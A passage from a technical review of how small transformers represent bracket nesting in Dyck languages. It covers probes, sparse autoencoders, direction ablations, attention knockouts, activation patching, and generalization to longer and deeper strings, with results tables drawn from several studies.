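There is little evidence about the full stack for languages in which the order of bracket types matters. Sharma and colleagues probed transformers trained on Dyck-(20,10) for depth, the bracket type at the top of the stack, and tree distance (the number of steps between two brackets in the nesting tree). The probe for type was always right, and the other two did much worse. None of the probes tested for the types below the top, and even perfect tree distances would give only the shape of the nesting.

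The nearest evidence on separate types comes from Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*. They trained a two-layer transformer on Dyck-2 and applied a sparse autoencoder to the output of its first layer. A sparse autoencoder learns to rebuild each vector from a limited number of active features. Unlike a probe, it receives no labels, so the researchers have to work out afterwards what each feature represents. They found these features in the Dyck-2 model:

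| Proposed meaning of the feature | Correlation with its activity |
|---|---|
| Depth of 11 or more | 0.924 |
| "Empty stack of type 0" | 0.925 |
| "Empty stack of type 1" | 0.814 |
| All brackets at depth 0, plus the first opening bracket and all closing brackets at depth 1 | 0.912 |

The two "empty stack" features seem to indicate that no bracket of a particular type is open. If so, the first layer contains some information about each type separately, which the lookup network does not need at that stage. But this is again information about counts, not about which type is on top or the order of the others beneath it.

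Menon and colleagues also found features whose value at an opening bracket determines their value at the matching closing bracket, usually at low depths. These features could help a model match brackets, but they could also reflect the depth that the two brackets share.

The correlations should be treated with some caution because Menon and colleagues chose the features by inspection. The autoencoder behind the table had 1,024 features, so a few close matches are less surprising than a close match for a feature chosen in advance. The method was also sensitive to its settings. When the transformer ran on the autoencoder's rebuilt vectors instead of the originals, it produced valid Dyck-2 strings about 50% of the time on average under the best settings and almost never under the worst. The researchers looked for features only in autoencoders that rebuilt the vectors well.

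Probes have recovered several levels of structure at once in models of richer grammars. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 12-layer GPT-2 models on artificial grammars whose strings can reach 729 symbols. For each symbol, a linear probe predicted the phrases that contain it at different levels of the grammar. The probe combined the final layer's vectors from all positions, with weights that depended only on position. The results for the standard model on the hardest grammar were:

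| Level of phrase | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest phrases | 100% | 71.3% |
| Second level | 97.6% | 49.9% |
| Third level | 94.3% | 44.6% |
| Fourth level | 88.4% | 59.1% |
| Largest phrases | 85.9% | 68.6% |

Probe accuracy needs to be compared with an untrained baseline, because a probe can score well even on random weights. For the largest phrases, the probe's accuracy is 85.9%, only 17 points higher than with random weights. At the third level, training raises accuracy by almost 50 points.

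Nandakumar and colleagues point out that their hand-built grammar network also stores phrase symbols in small linear subspaces, where a linear probe could find them. Their network does not use superposition, in which features overlap so that more of them fit than there are dimensions, so it may be more neatly organized than a trained network.

Allen-Zhu and Li could identify a phrase from the vector at its last symbol or at the positions immediately beside it. Because several phrases can end at the same symbol, the vectors around that symbol can hold information about several levels. But these phrases have just finished, while a stack records brackets that are still open. After `( [ ]`, the finished phrase is the square pair, and the stack contains the round bracket.

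Allen-Zhu and Li also found that positions at the ends of phrases attend strongly to the nearest earlier phrase ends. This suggests that information about an earlier phrase can stay where that phrase ended until a later position attends to it. A bracket model could keep its stack in the same way, storing each open bracket's type at that bracket's position. A probe that reads only the latest position would then miss most of the stack.

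## Does the model use the depth that a probe can read?

A probe can show that a model's activations encode depth, but the model may never use it. To test this, researchers change the activations while the model runs and check whether its predictions change. In models trained on nested brackets, removing depth near the output hardly affects the choice of closing bracket. Depth still seems to matter earlier in the computation, when the model locates the top of the stack, which is the most recent unclosed bracket.

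### What the probes could read

Sharma and colleagues measured how often their two-layer Dyck-(20,10) models predict the right closing bracket when its partner is at least 10 positions back. This long-distance accuracy ranged from 98.2% to 100%, depending on the width of the network.

Their probes read the output of the second layer. The two weaker ones, a regression for depth and a probe for tree distance, had these scores:

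| Test strings | Depth, correlation | Depth, R² | Distance, correlation | Distance, R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to the probe's training strings | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.35 | −0.17 |
| Longer | 0.18 | −2.20 | 0.18 | −1.98 |
| Deeper | 0.38 | −1.00 | 0.19 | −1.18 |

The longer and deeper strings were new to the probes but not to the transformer. For the second row, the probes were trained on strings of up to 64 symbols and tested on strings of at least 128. For the third, they were trained on strings at most four levels deep and tested on strings at least eight levels deep. The transformer's training strings had up to 512 symbols and came from a language that allows ten levels. Its long-distance accuracy stayed at 99.4% or higher on all three sets, so the falling probe scores show that the probes' rules did not generalize to the longer and deeper strings.

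Depth was only partly readable in this model, even on familiar strings. Sharma and colleagues trained four other models on harder languages, using 20 times as many strings, and depth was easier to read in those, with R² between 0.71 and 0.89. These four models are therefore a better test of whether readable depth is also useful.

### Removing depth and distance

To ablate a direction, researchers subtract the part of each vector that lies along it. If w is a vector of length 1 that points in the probe's direction, the ablation replaces a vector h with

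h′ = h − (w · h) w

Everything at right angles to w stays the same. Researchers can remove several directions at once, and the number removed is the rank of the ablation.

Removing depth in this way did not lower long-distance accuracy at all in the four harder models. For distance, Sharma and colleagues compared the probe's directions with the same number of random ones in the original model, whose vectors have 64 entries:

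| Directions removed | Accuracy lost, probe's directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Surprisingly, random directions do more damage. This is likely because the vector has to encode the type of the next closing bracket, and a random direction usually overlaps with that encoding. The distance probe's first few directions seem to avoid it.

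The distance result is hard to interpret in any case. The probe's R² was negative even on familiar strings, so its predictions were worse than always guessing the average distance. Removing the directions found by such a poor probe gives little evidence about whether the model uses distance.

### Cutting the link to the stack top

Sharma and colleagues also intervened on attention. In an attention knockout, the experimenter sets one attention score to minus infinity before the softmax, so one position can no longer attend to another. The remaining weights still add up to 1.

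They cut the second layer's link from the predicting position to the stack top. Averaged over the four harder models, long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967. Cutting a random link lowered it by only 0.014. The table compares the accuracy left after cutting the stack-top link with the accuracy of guessing among the k closing brackets:

| Language | Attention on the stack top | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Guessing the type |
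|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20,18) | 98.6% | 99.99% | 4.6% | 5.0% |
| Dyck-(30,14) | 98.3% | 99.81% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Dyck-(40,10) | 99.0% | 99.93% | 2.2% | 2.5% |
| Dyck-(40,18) | 98.3% | 99.86% | 2.7% | 2.5% |

The values in the last two columns are nearly equal. Without the link, the models do about as well as they would with only the information that a bracket had to close, and not its type.

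The hand-built lookup network would fail in a similar way. At the end of `( ( ) [ ( )`, its head normally attends to the square bracket at position 4. If we block attention to it, the round bracket at position 2 has the highest remaining score, because it has the same depth, even though it is already closed. The network then predicts a round closing bracket. In a random string with k bracket types, a substitute like this has the right type with probability of only about 1/k.

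The small loss from cutting a random link may occur because that link is sometimes the one to the stack top. A random choice would pick the stack-top link about 1.4% of the time, since uniform attention would give the stack top about 1.4% of the weight on average. If Sharma and colleagues did not exclude this link from the random choices, these cases alone would lower accuracy by about 0.014.

The knockout alone does not rule out the averaging solution that Wen and colleagues described. An averaging network would also fail if we cut the link to the stack top, because all the matched brackets cancel and it relies on the stack top's contribution. The evidence for a lookup comes from combining the knockout with the attention weights. These models put over 98% of their attention on the stack top, which leaves less than 2% for an average over everything else.

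### Activation patching

Activation patching finds out where in a network some information arrives. Sharma and colleagues used it as follows:

1. Take a valid string and make a corrupted copy by changing the type of one opening bracket that has a partner.
2. Run the model on both strings. Keep only the pairs in which the corrupted string makes the model predict the wrong closing bracket.
3. Run the corrupted string again, but replace the vector at one position and one stage with the vector from the valid string.
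4. Check whether the model now predicts the original closing bracket.

The experiment tested patching at five stages: after the embedding, and after the attention and feed-forward blocks of both layers. At the position that predicts the closing bracket, patching before the second layer's attention had essentially no effect, but patching right after it restored the correct prediction every time.

The architecture guarantees the full recovery. After the second layer's attention, no later step moves information between positions, so the prediction at a position depends only on the vector there. If that vector comes from the valid run, the rest of the network must produce the valid run's output. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix, calling the perfect score "an architectural identity".

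The lack of recovery before that stage is more informative, although it is also guaranteed right after the embedding, because both strings have the same symbol at the predicting position. Recovery after the first layer could have been above zero, because that layer could already have copied the type of the opening bracket to the predicting position. The result shows that it had not done so in a usable form.

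This experiment cannot show whether the model uses depth, because changing a bracket's type leaves every depth the same. A test of depth would need a corrupted string with different nesting, for example one in which an opening bracket becomes a closing one. Patching also cannot distinguish a lookup from an average, since both would bring in the type during the second layer's attention.

### Removing the directions from queries and keys

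One result in the appendix complicates the claim that the models do not use the structure their probes can read. Sharma and colleagues translated the probe's directions into the spaces of the second layer's queries and keys, removed them there, and recomputed the attention weights:

| Size of the removed subspace | Change in attention on the stack top |
|---|---|
| 8 | −0.778 |
| 16 | −0.816 |
| 32 | −0.890 |

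The normal weight on the stack top is about 0.98, so the head had almost lost the ability to find it. Removing the directions from only the queries or only the keys also had a strong effect, as we would expect if the head compares depths, because a comparison needs both sides. Keeping only these directions disrupted attention as well. Depth alone would not be enough in the hand-built network either, because the score there also needs to favor opening brackets and recent positions.

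Sharma and colleagues conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the readable structure. The evidence is weaker than it looks from the numbers, for two reasons. They report no comparison with random directions in the queries and keys, although random directions did a lot of damage in the earlier test. The subspaces also probably come from the distance probe, since a regression for depth provides only one direction. The experiment therefore supports the claim that the lookup uses information about nesting, but it does not show that this information is depth.

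### Where the ablation acts and what the score measures

The two removal experiments give different results because they act at different points in the computation. Sharma and colleagues fitted the probes to the second layer's output and apparently removed the directions there too. The lookup is finished by then, so removing depth can only show whether the final output map uses it.

Erasing the depth vector just before the output map would also leave every prediction unchanged in the network that Yao and colleagues built by hand, even though the network depends on depth. Its second attention block uses depth to find the stack top, and its last feed-forward network uses depth to determine whether another bracket may open. Both steps are finished before the output map runs.

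Long-distance accuracy has a similar limitation, because it does not test whether the model can still recognize depths 0 and D, as a generator must. It covers only positions where a closing bracket comes next, and correct predictions there depend on the type of the stack top. Suppose a model loses this depth information at position 5 of `( [ ] [ ( ) ]`, where the depth is 3 and D = 3. It might wrongly give some probability to another opening bracket but still rank the round closing bracket first. A better measure for depth would be the probability that the model gives to opening brackets at the maximum depth and to ending the string while brackets are still open.

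### An ablation can leave the information behind

Ablation can also fail to remove what it targets. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, suggests checking for this by training a new probe on the vectors after the ablation. If the new probe works as well as the old one, the information is still there.

Jiang trained four-layer networks to output the nesting depth in Dyck-2 strings up to ten levels deep. Removing the probe's direction after the transformer's first layer reduced its accuracy by close to a third. A new probe could still read the depth perfectly, so the ablation had not removed the depth information but had damaged the form of it that later layers use.

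The hand-built depth vectors show how this can happen. If we remove the first entry, the second still has a different value for each depth (0, 0.24, 0.55 and 0.83 when D = 3), so a new probe can recover the depth. But the attention head is not refitted, and for a query at depth 2, its dot products with keys at depths 1, 2 and 3 become 0.13, 0.31 and 0.46, so it now attends most to the deepest bracket.

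An ablation can also have little effect even when the model needs the ablated variable. Jiang fine-tuned Mamba-130M, a pretrained network that uses a recurrent state instead of attention, to output depth. Removing the probe's direction after the 20th of its 24 layers reduced its above-chance accuracy by 46.3%. After the last layer, where the probe was most accurate, removing the probe's direction reduced it by only 0.67%. Depth was the required output, so the final vector must have contained it, but not only in that direction.

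Sharma and colleagues do not report refitting their probes, and one of their results suggests that the problem affects their work too. Removing the direction for the type of the stack top had a much smaller effect than cutting the attention link, which they took as further evidence that the model uses the stack top in its attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But the attention block writes its result to the residual stream, which is the output map's only input. If the model still predicted the right type after the ablation, the type must still have been in the stream.

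### Other training runs and a test with sentences

Sharma and colleagues repeated the main experiment from different random starting weights. Most runs learned the same lookup in the second layer. One run reached similar accuracy with a specialized head in the first layer instead, but they did not explain how it works.

That first-layer head cannot always find the stack top on its own. In the first layer, an attention score depends only on the symbols and positions of the two tokens. Compare the prefixes `( [ [ ] ]` and `( ) [ [ ]`. Both have a round opening bracket at position 1, a square one at position 3 and a square closing bracket at position 5, but the stack top is position 1 in the first prefix and position 3 in the second. A first-layer head at position 5 gives position 1 the same score in both prefixes, and likewise position 3, so it cannot favor the correct position in both. The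 second layer must therefore also contribute in the unusual run.

They also trained the same kind of transformer on artificial sentences. Each had one subject, up to three distracting nouns in phrases such as "near the lamps", and a final marker where the model had to choose a singular or plural verb. Accuracy was above 99%. In three of four runs, cutting the second layer's link from the verb to the subject lowered accuracy to chance. In the fourth, the model also used the first layer and failed only when they cut the link in both layers.

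This shows that a single attention link can be essential outside bracket strings too. The task does not test nesting, because the model can find the only subject in the sentence without counting levels. Sharma and colleagues note that both of their tasks depend on retrieving one token, which may favor sharp attention.

### When depth decides the output

Singh found the opposite with one-layer transformers trained on Shuffle-k, where different bracket types may cross. The models learned to predict the set of permitted next symbols perfectly on the validation strings.

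Singh trained a linear classifier to read the depth of one bracket type, as Tiwari and colleagues did. Singh then used singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions of a matrix, to identify the most important one in the classifier's weights. Removing this direction from the final vectors reduced whole-string accuracy on Shuffle-6 to nearly 0%, while removing random directions had no effect. Accuracy at individual positions fell much less.

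A short calculation explains the gap between the two scores. The output map computes a number u · h + b for each closing bracket, and permits the bracket if the number is positive. After the ablation, the number becomes

u · h − (w · h)(u · w) + b

The effect therefore depends on the overlap u · w between the removed direction and the one that the output map uses. If the two directions are the same, only b is left, and the model gives the same answer for that bracket at every position. In `( [ ) ]`, the round count is 1, 1, 0 and 0, so a model that always permits a round closing bracket is right at the first two positions and wrong at the last two. Any string with a round pair has some positions where a round closing bracket is allowed and some where it is not, so the model makes at least one mistake in every such string, even if it is right at most positions.

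The design has several limits:

- Singh removed the direction after all the transformer's computation and reran only the output map. The experiment shows what the output map reads, but not how the network uses depth internally. Singh names an intervention inside the network as the next step.
- The output needs only to distinguish a count of zero from a positive count. The output map is linear, so an accurate model must hold this distinction in a form that a linear probe can find. The removed direction may carry only this distinction and not the full depth.
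- Singh takes the collapse as a sign that the model has no alternative encoding of depth. But the output map's weights are fixed, so it could not switch to another copy if there were one. A refitted probe would be needed to check.
- A random direction in 64 dimensions overlaps very little with any particular direction, so it makes an easy comparison.

The last limit is probably not serious. In similar experiments, Jiang compared the probe's direction with random directions along which the activations varied about as much. Removing these still eliminated at most 0.4% of the accuracy above chance.

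Jiang also tested the depth-trained transformer with a version of the intervention that Singh left for later, repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction. Removing 32 of the 128 dimensions this way after the first layer reduced the model's accuracy above chance by 83%, while removing 32 random dimensions reduced it by 4%. This difference shows that the later layers relied on this part of the vector. The erasure was incomplete, since a new probe still predicted the depth correctly 31% of the time after 100 removals, compared with 9% by chance.

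Depth also decides the output in the list-closing circuit that Gao and colleagues traced in a code model. The later attention head uses the averaged count of open brackets as its query. Only a nested list gives a score high enough to draw the head's attention away from a fixed alternative, so the head turns a gradual count into a yes-or-no decision. Across their tasks, the models still worked when Gao and colleagues replaced everything outside such small circuits with its average activity, but performance dropped severely when they removed the circuits and kept everything else.

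### Depth as an answer and as an address

The results from Singh and from Sharma and colleagues are compatible, because depth has a different role in the two kinds of language. In Shuffle-k, the permitted closing brackets are exactly those whose count is above zero, so the counts determine the output. In Dyck-k with two or more types, the network uses depth to locate a bracket, and the output depends on that bracket's type. The network no longer needs the depth after this lookup.

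The hand-built networks predict what should happen when we remove depth at different stages:

| Stage at which depth disappears | Shuffle-k | Dyck-(k,D) |
|---|---|---|
| Just before the output map | The network no longer knows which types may close | No effect |
| Between the second layer's attention and feed-forward blocks | No such stage in a one-layer network | The closing type is still right, but the network no longer knows whether another bracket may open |
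| Before the second layer's attention | No such stage in a one-layer network | The head finds the wrong bracket, so the closing type is often wrong |

Singh's result fits the first row for Shuffle-k, and the residual ablation by Sharma and colleagues fits it for Dyck-(k,D). Their query and key experiment fits the last row, subject to the reservations about random directions and distance. Neither study tested the case in the middle row.

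*Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) offers some support, from a different task, for the idea that transformers use depth as an address. It examines a transformer that learned the zeta map, a rule for rearranging one Dyck-1 string into another. A linear probe recovered the depth at each input position with 84% accuracy, and the part of the network that produces the output seemed to select input positions by their depth. This evidence comes from attention patterns and a probe, not from an experiment that removed the depth information.

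The required output also affects what a model stores. Jiang trained some four-layer transformers to output the type of the stack top and others to output depth, using the same Dyck-2 strings. The test positions were closing brackets after which the stack top was a bracket at least eight symbols back. Jiang chose them so that neither bracket counts nor the last four symbols revealed the answer. After the third layer, a probe read the type of the stack top with 96.1% accuracy in the models trained to output type and 54.3% in those trained to output depth (chance is 50%). This difference did not reappear in models with 1.4 billion parameters once Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy.

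The two bracket studies differ in other ways, including the number of layers, the accuracy measure and the method for choosing directions, so the role of depth may not be the only reason their results differ. Researchers could test that role directly in a single model trained on Dyck-(k,D) by removing depth from the first layer's output, refitting a probe to confirm that it is gone, and running the second layer on what remains. If the model uses depth to find the bracket it must close next, it should then attend to the wrong brackets and often choose the wrong closing type. Removing depth after that attention step should leave the closing type correct.

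## What happens on strings longer or deeper than those seen in training?

Small transformers trained on nested brackets can usually process new arrangements of brackets at depths seen in training. They can also process longer strings if their position encoding still works beyond the training length. They make many more mistakes when the brackets nest more deeply than in training.

Almost all the evidence on longer or deeper strings concerns single-pass prediction, in which the network runs through its layers once and answers without writing out any steps. Language models that write out their reasoning first can store the stack in their own text, so they need separate tests.

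### Longer, rearranged and deeper strings

Suppose a model trains on strings from Dyck-(2,3) with at most eight symbols. A test string can differ from the training data in its length, its depth or its bracket structure, which is the order of opening and closing brackets without their types:

| What is new | Example | Symbols | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | `( [ ] [ ( ) ] ) ( [ ] )` | 12 | 3 |
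| Structure | `( ( ) ) [ [ ] ]`, if no training string has this order | 8 | 2 |
| Depth | `( [ ( [ ] ) ] )` | 8 | 4 |

These tests overlap because any string longer or deeper than the training strings also has a new structure. In a language with no depth bound, longer random strings also tend to be deeper, so the drop in accuracy that Ebrahimi and colleagues found on longer strings combines the effects of length and depth.

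New structures are also very common. With n pairs of brackets, the number of possible structures is the Catalan number

C_n = (2n)! / (n! (n + 1)!)

Ignoring bracket type, four pairs of brackets can form 14 balanced structures, and fourteen pairs can form 2,674,440. A training set of 200,000 strings therefore contains only a small share of the structures with 28 brackets, and almost every new string longer than that has a structure not seen in training.

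### Longer strings and position encodings

Yao and colleagues tested length on Dyck-(8,10). They trained transformers on strings of up to 700 symbols and tested them on strings of 701 to 1,400. No string went deeper than ten levels, and the training strings were long enough for random nesting to reach every depth. The models had between one and ten layers, with one attention head per layer, and used one of three position encodings:

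- sine and cosine waves, added to the symbol's vector;
- a learned vector for each position, also added to the symbol's vector;
- the single number i/6000 for position i, kept in a separate entry.

A prediction counted as correct if the right closing bracket got more than 80% of the probability the model assigned to all closing brackets. At the training lengths, all three encodings gave nearly perfect accuracy in models with at least two layers, but on the longer strings only the single-number encoding did.

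Learned position vectors fail because training never adjusts the ones for positions 701 to 1,400. These stay close to their random starting values, and adding them to the symbols' vectors disturbs the information about the brackets. The sine and cosine encoding defines a vector for every position, but the network has only learned to use the combinations of values that occur in the first 700.

The single number that encodes position keeps increasing on longer strings, from about 0.12 at position 700 to 0.23 at position 1,400. A head that learned to attend more to larger numbers will therefore still attend most to the most recent bracket.

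The fixed divisor in i/6000 also keeps neighboring positions 1/6000 apart at any string length. A head whose scores are large enough to separate two brackets at the same depth can therefore still do so in longer strings. In the hand-built network, the position term is i/n, which puts neighboring positions closer together as the string gets longer, so i/n requires a length-dependent multiplier.

The single number differs from the other two encodings both in its form and in having its own entry, so the experiment does not show which property matters more. Yao and colleagues conclude that both are needed. They also trained two-layer models with the single-number encoding on 16 languages with up to 128 bracket types and 15 levels of nesting. In every language, accuracy was above 94% on strings up to twice the training length.

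The encoding was less successful on ordinary text. A language model trained with it to fill in missing words in WikiText-103 had a validation loss of 1.55, compared with 1.31 for one with learned position vectors.

Length can still cause problems even with a good position encoding. In the models that Wen and colleagues trained, matched brackets did not cancel completely. The small remainders built up over long strings, and a penalty that reduced them improved accuracy.

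### New bracket structures

In *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023) trained transformers with 2 to 10 layers on 200,000 Dyck-(20,10) strings, using ten random starts for each number of layers. They tested the models on 20,000 strings whose structures did not occur in the training data. The models had to choose the right closing bracket when its matching opening bracket was at least 10 positions back.

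Accuracy on ordinary validation strings levelled off early, but accuracy on new structures kept rising long afterwards. Murty and colleagues call this structural grokking, after "grokking", which is generalization that appears long after a model fits its training data. Training lasted 400,000 steps of eight strings each, or about 16 passes through the data.

They show the bracket results as a plot and give figures in the text for two English tasks. Those figures compare stopping when validation accuracy levels off with training to the end:

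| Task | Early stopping | Full training |
|---|---|---|
| Turning statements into questions | just under 40% | just under 90% |
| Changing the tense of a verb | just under 50% | just under 80% |

On these English tasks, models with a medium number of layers generalized best. They did not report such a pattern for brackets.

The late improvement on brackets may partly reflect string length. Friedman and colleagues recreated the test and found that strings with familiar structures had at most 30 tokens, although the training strings had up to 512. Longer strings almost never repeat a structure by chance. A comparison of familiar and new structures is therefore also a comparison of short and long strings.

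To separate the two effects, they split the strings with new structures into those of up to 32 tokens and those that were longer. Their models were almost perfect on new structures. Results on the longer group were nearly identical to those on fresh strings drawn in the same way as the training data, so for long strings, testing on new structures is close to an ordinary test on unseen data.

A transformer that matches brackets by depth can handle new structures because an arrangement such as `( ( ) ) [ [ ] ]`, even if it is new, contains only depths and positions that occurred in training. If the first layer computes the depths correctly, the second layer can compare them the same way it does for training strings.

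### Strings with more levels

Friedman and colleagues also tested their Dyck-(20,10) models on deeper strings. They sampled from Dyck-(20,20) and kept strings that reached a depth of at least 10. The strings were still limited to 512 tokens, so every position had a trained vector and only the depth exceeded the training range.

Accuracy fell to about 75%, averaged over three training runs. Guessing among 20 closing brackets would give 5%. That 75% figure covers brackets at depths seen in training as well as at new depths. The models still did well at depths 11 and 12.

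The models were also small. Friedman and colleagues chose a width of 32 because it was the smallest they tried that consistently exceeded 99% accuracy on new strings with depths seen in training. They did not test whether wider models handle deeper nesting better.

The learned solution resembled the hand-built one, but the first layer's broad attention gave extra weight to the first token. The layer's value vectors for opening and closing brackets lay on opposite sides, as counting requires, but they also encoded position and bracket type.

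In the second layer, the queries and keys had a simple geometry:

- the direction of a vector showed the depth;
- its length showed the position, with longer vectors for later positions;
- another component had opposite signs for odd and even depths.

This is enough to find the stack top. If a query has length q, a key has length r, and the angle between them is φ, the score is q · r · cos φ. Among keys that point in the right direction, the most recent is the longest, so it has the highest score.

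However, a recent bracket at the wrong depth can also get the highest attention score if its key points in nearly the right direction. For example, with a query of length 1, a recent key of length 1.05 whose cosine with the query is 0.97 scores 1.02, while an older key of length 1 in exactly the right direction scores 1. The hand-built network avoids this by adding the position term separately and limiting it to 1.

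At depths not seen in training, the vectors roughly continued the pattern. Friedman and colleagues take this as a sign of some systematic generalization. But these vectors were less well separated than those at familiar depths, which makes this kind of confusion more likely.

### Why the errors land two levels away

When the models chose the wrong closing bracket at the shallower depths, the second layer usually attended most to a bracket two levels too high or too low. Errors of one level would seem more likely, because neighboring depths have the most similar directions.

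The component for odd and even depths explains the difference. Depth is odd at odd positions and even at even ones, so a model can use this component to rule out half the positions in the prefix.

We can see the effect by adding such a component to the hand-built depth vectors for D = 10. Suppose it is 0.5 for odd depths and −0.5 for even ones. It then adds 0.25 to the dot product when both depths are odd or both are even, and subtracts 0.25 otherwise. For a query at depth 5, the scores are:

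| Depth of the key | Depth vectors alone | With the odd/even component |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.956 | 1.206 |
| 4 | 0.988 | 0.738 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 1.250 |
| 6 | 0.986 | 0.736 |
| 7 | 0.946 | 1.196 |

The depths most easily confused with the correct one are now 3 and 7, because the component makes neighboring depths easy to rule out but doesn't help separate depths two levels apart.

The model should also be able to tell whether the depth is odd or even at new depths, because this depends only on the position. A model that was never trained on depth 15 can still identify it as odd, even if it cannot distinguish it from 13.

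### What simplified versions of the attention missed

Friedman and colleagues tested whether a simplified description of the second layer would predict these errors. They replaced the layer's queries and keys with simpler ones, reran the model and compared the results.

One method simplified a transformer by keeping only the main directions of its queries and keys, calculated from 1,000 training strings. With eight directions, the simplified model made errors similar to the full model's at shallow depths, but it did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the full model often succeeded. Judging the full model by the simplified one would therefore underestimate how well it generalizes. The full model may use extra directions for deeper levels, which an analysis based only on shallower strings would miss.

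Another method sorted the queries and keys into 16 clusters each and replaced every vector with the center of its cluster. Most query clusters matched a particular depth, and the nearest key cluster usually matched the same depth, although some were two levels off. This version also predicted the model's behavior less well on new structures and greater depths. On short strings with new structures, both methods tended to make the head attend to a bracket that was too early by an even number of positions. They kept the distinction between odd and even but lost some of the finer information about depth.

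The last method left the queries and keys unchanged and gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position. It closely matched the original model on every test except the one with deeper strings, where it was slightly more accurate. The improvement was largest at high depths and where the original model already attended most to the right bracket.

This result shows that the head can fail even when it ranks the correct bracket first. It sometimes gives too much weight to other brackets, so its output mixes several bracket types. Checking only the top-ranked position would miss this error.

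### Why new depths are harder than new lengths

For longer strings, a transformer can reuse the depth vectors it learned in training, but it needs new vectors for any depth it didn't see there. The hand-built networks show what can go wrong on longer or deeper strings.

The generator that Yao and colleagues built makes its depth vectors from the two numbers d and D + 2 − d. For D = 10, the vectors at and beyond the bound are:

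| Depth | Depth vector |
|---|---|
| 10 | (0.196, 0.981) |
| 11 | (0.091, 0.996) |
| 12 | (0, 1) |
| 13 | (0, 0.997) |
| 14 | (0, 0.990) |

Depths 11 and 12 still have their own directions. Beyond depth 12, D + 2 − d is negative and the network replaces it with zero, so the vectors for all these depths point the same way. A query at depth 14 then scores 0.990 with a key at depth 12 but 0.980 with one at depth 14, so the head attends to the wrong level.

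The trained models also did well at depths 11 and 12, but this match with the hand-built network may be a coincidence, because nothing forced them to learn its formula. If the hand-built network stored a separate entry for each depth instead of using a formula, it would have no entry for depth 11.

Hayakawa and Sato use a formula without D, which avoids this collapse, but it still places deeper levels closer together. With their constant c set to 10, the gap in the dot product shrinks from 0.0014 for depths 9 and 10 to 0.0002 for depths 19 and 20. The head would need scores more than six times as large to separate the deeper pair equally well.

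Softmax attention is very sensitive to such gaps. If the correct bracket scores g points more than each of m rivals, its weight is

1 / (1 + m · e^(−g))

| Rivals m | Score gap g | Weight on the correct bracket |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 6 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 6 | 29% |
| 100 | 3 | 17% |

A longer string adds competing positions, but a slightly larger score gap can offset them. Ten times as many competing positions require a gap only about 2.3 points larger, since ln 10 is about 2.3. Greater depth can shrink the gap, and halving it here does more damage than multiplying the number of competing positions by ten.

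A model with learned position vectors can fail on strings just longer than the longest one in training, even if their nesting depth is familiar. Once the position encoding can handle longer strings, extra depth is harder for the model than extra length.

### Can training find a rule that works at any depth?

For some bracket tasks, suitable weights exist but training fails to find them. In *Depth Extrapolation of Decoders Trained on Nested Structures*, Richard derived weights for a simple transformer that completes any prefix of parentheses, however deep. Transformers trained by gradient descent needed many examples and wide vectors to do well on test strings close in depth to the training strings, and they did poorly when the depths differed more. This training failure is separate from the impossibility results for unlimited depth, which depend on assumptions about the network.

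Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2026), in *Unraveling Syntax*, found a similar weakness in a task that hardly needs a stack. They trained a small transformer on a grammar with one type of parenthesis. Inside an open parenthesis, the string either opens another one, with probability 0.8, or contains the letter `a`, with probability 0.2. They then lengthened the prefix in two ways:

- by adding more finished groups `( a )` at the same depth;
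- by opening more and more parentheses.

The prediction error stayed low as strings gained more finished bracket groups, but it rose as the nesting became deeper. The correct probabilities for the next symbol were the same in every case, so the model did not need to find an earlier bracket or know the exact depth. Its errors therefore cannot come from looking up the wrong stack top.

Deep nesting was not unusually rare in the training data either. About 13% of the outermost groups in this grammar begin with at least ten opening parentheses, since 0.8⁹ is 0.134. Fewer than one string in a million begins with ten copies of `( a )`, yet the model handled such prefixes well. Schulz and colleagues suspect that suitable weights exist and that gradient descent fails to reach them.

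Adding deeper examples to the training data can help, but it may weaken performance on long strings. Wei (2026), in *On the Emergence of Syntax by Means of Local Interaction*, trained a two-layer transformer to decide whether arithmetic expressions such as `id + ( id * id )` were valid, where `id` stands for any variable. The training expressions had at most 12 tokens and were mostly flat. Another version of the model trained on data with many more nested expressions, up to four levels deep:

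| Training data | Greatest depth handled | Accuracy at 100 tokens | At 500 tokens | At 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly flat | 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| More nested expressions | 7 | 74.5% | 82% | 75% |

The long test expressions were flat, and half the test sequences were invalid, so guessing would score 50%. The model trained on mostly flat data had perfect accuracy at 1,000 tokens but always rejected the five-token expression `( ( id ) )`.

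A model can succeed on long flat expressions without a stack by checking that variables and operators alternate. The depth test used valid expressions of the form `( ( ( id ) ) )`, so a model that had come to accept parentheses too readily would also score well on it.

Wei found the same trade-off in a neural cellular automaton, a network in which each cell of a grid repeatedly updates itself from its neighbors. This suggests that the training method, rather than attention, causes the trade-off. The training expressions were very short, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could learn both skills from examples that are long and deep.

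Evaluating an expression is harder than matching its brackets, because the value at each level depends on the values inside it. He (2026), in *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks*, trained GPT-2 to evaluate true-or-false expressions with at most five operators. The expressions used postfix notation, which puts each operator after its inputs and needs no brackets. With ten operators, accuracy fell as the nesting grew deeper:

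| Depth | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 62% | 54% | 51% |

Accuracy had an average correlation of −0.92 with depth when length was fixed, but only −0.21 with length when depth was fixed. The second figure understates the effect of length, because a correlation measures a steady trend and largely misses a sudden drop. At depth 4, accuracy fell from 100% with five operators to 66% with eight, then moved up and down without a clear trend.

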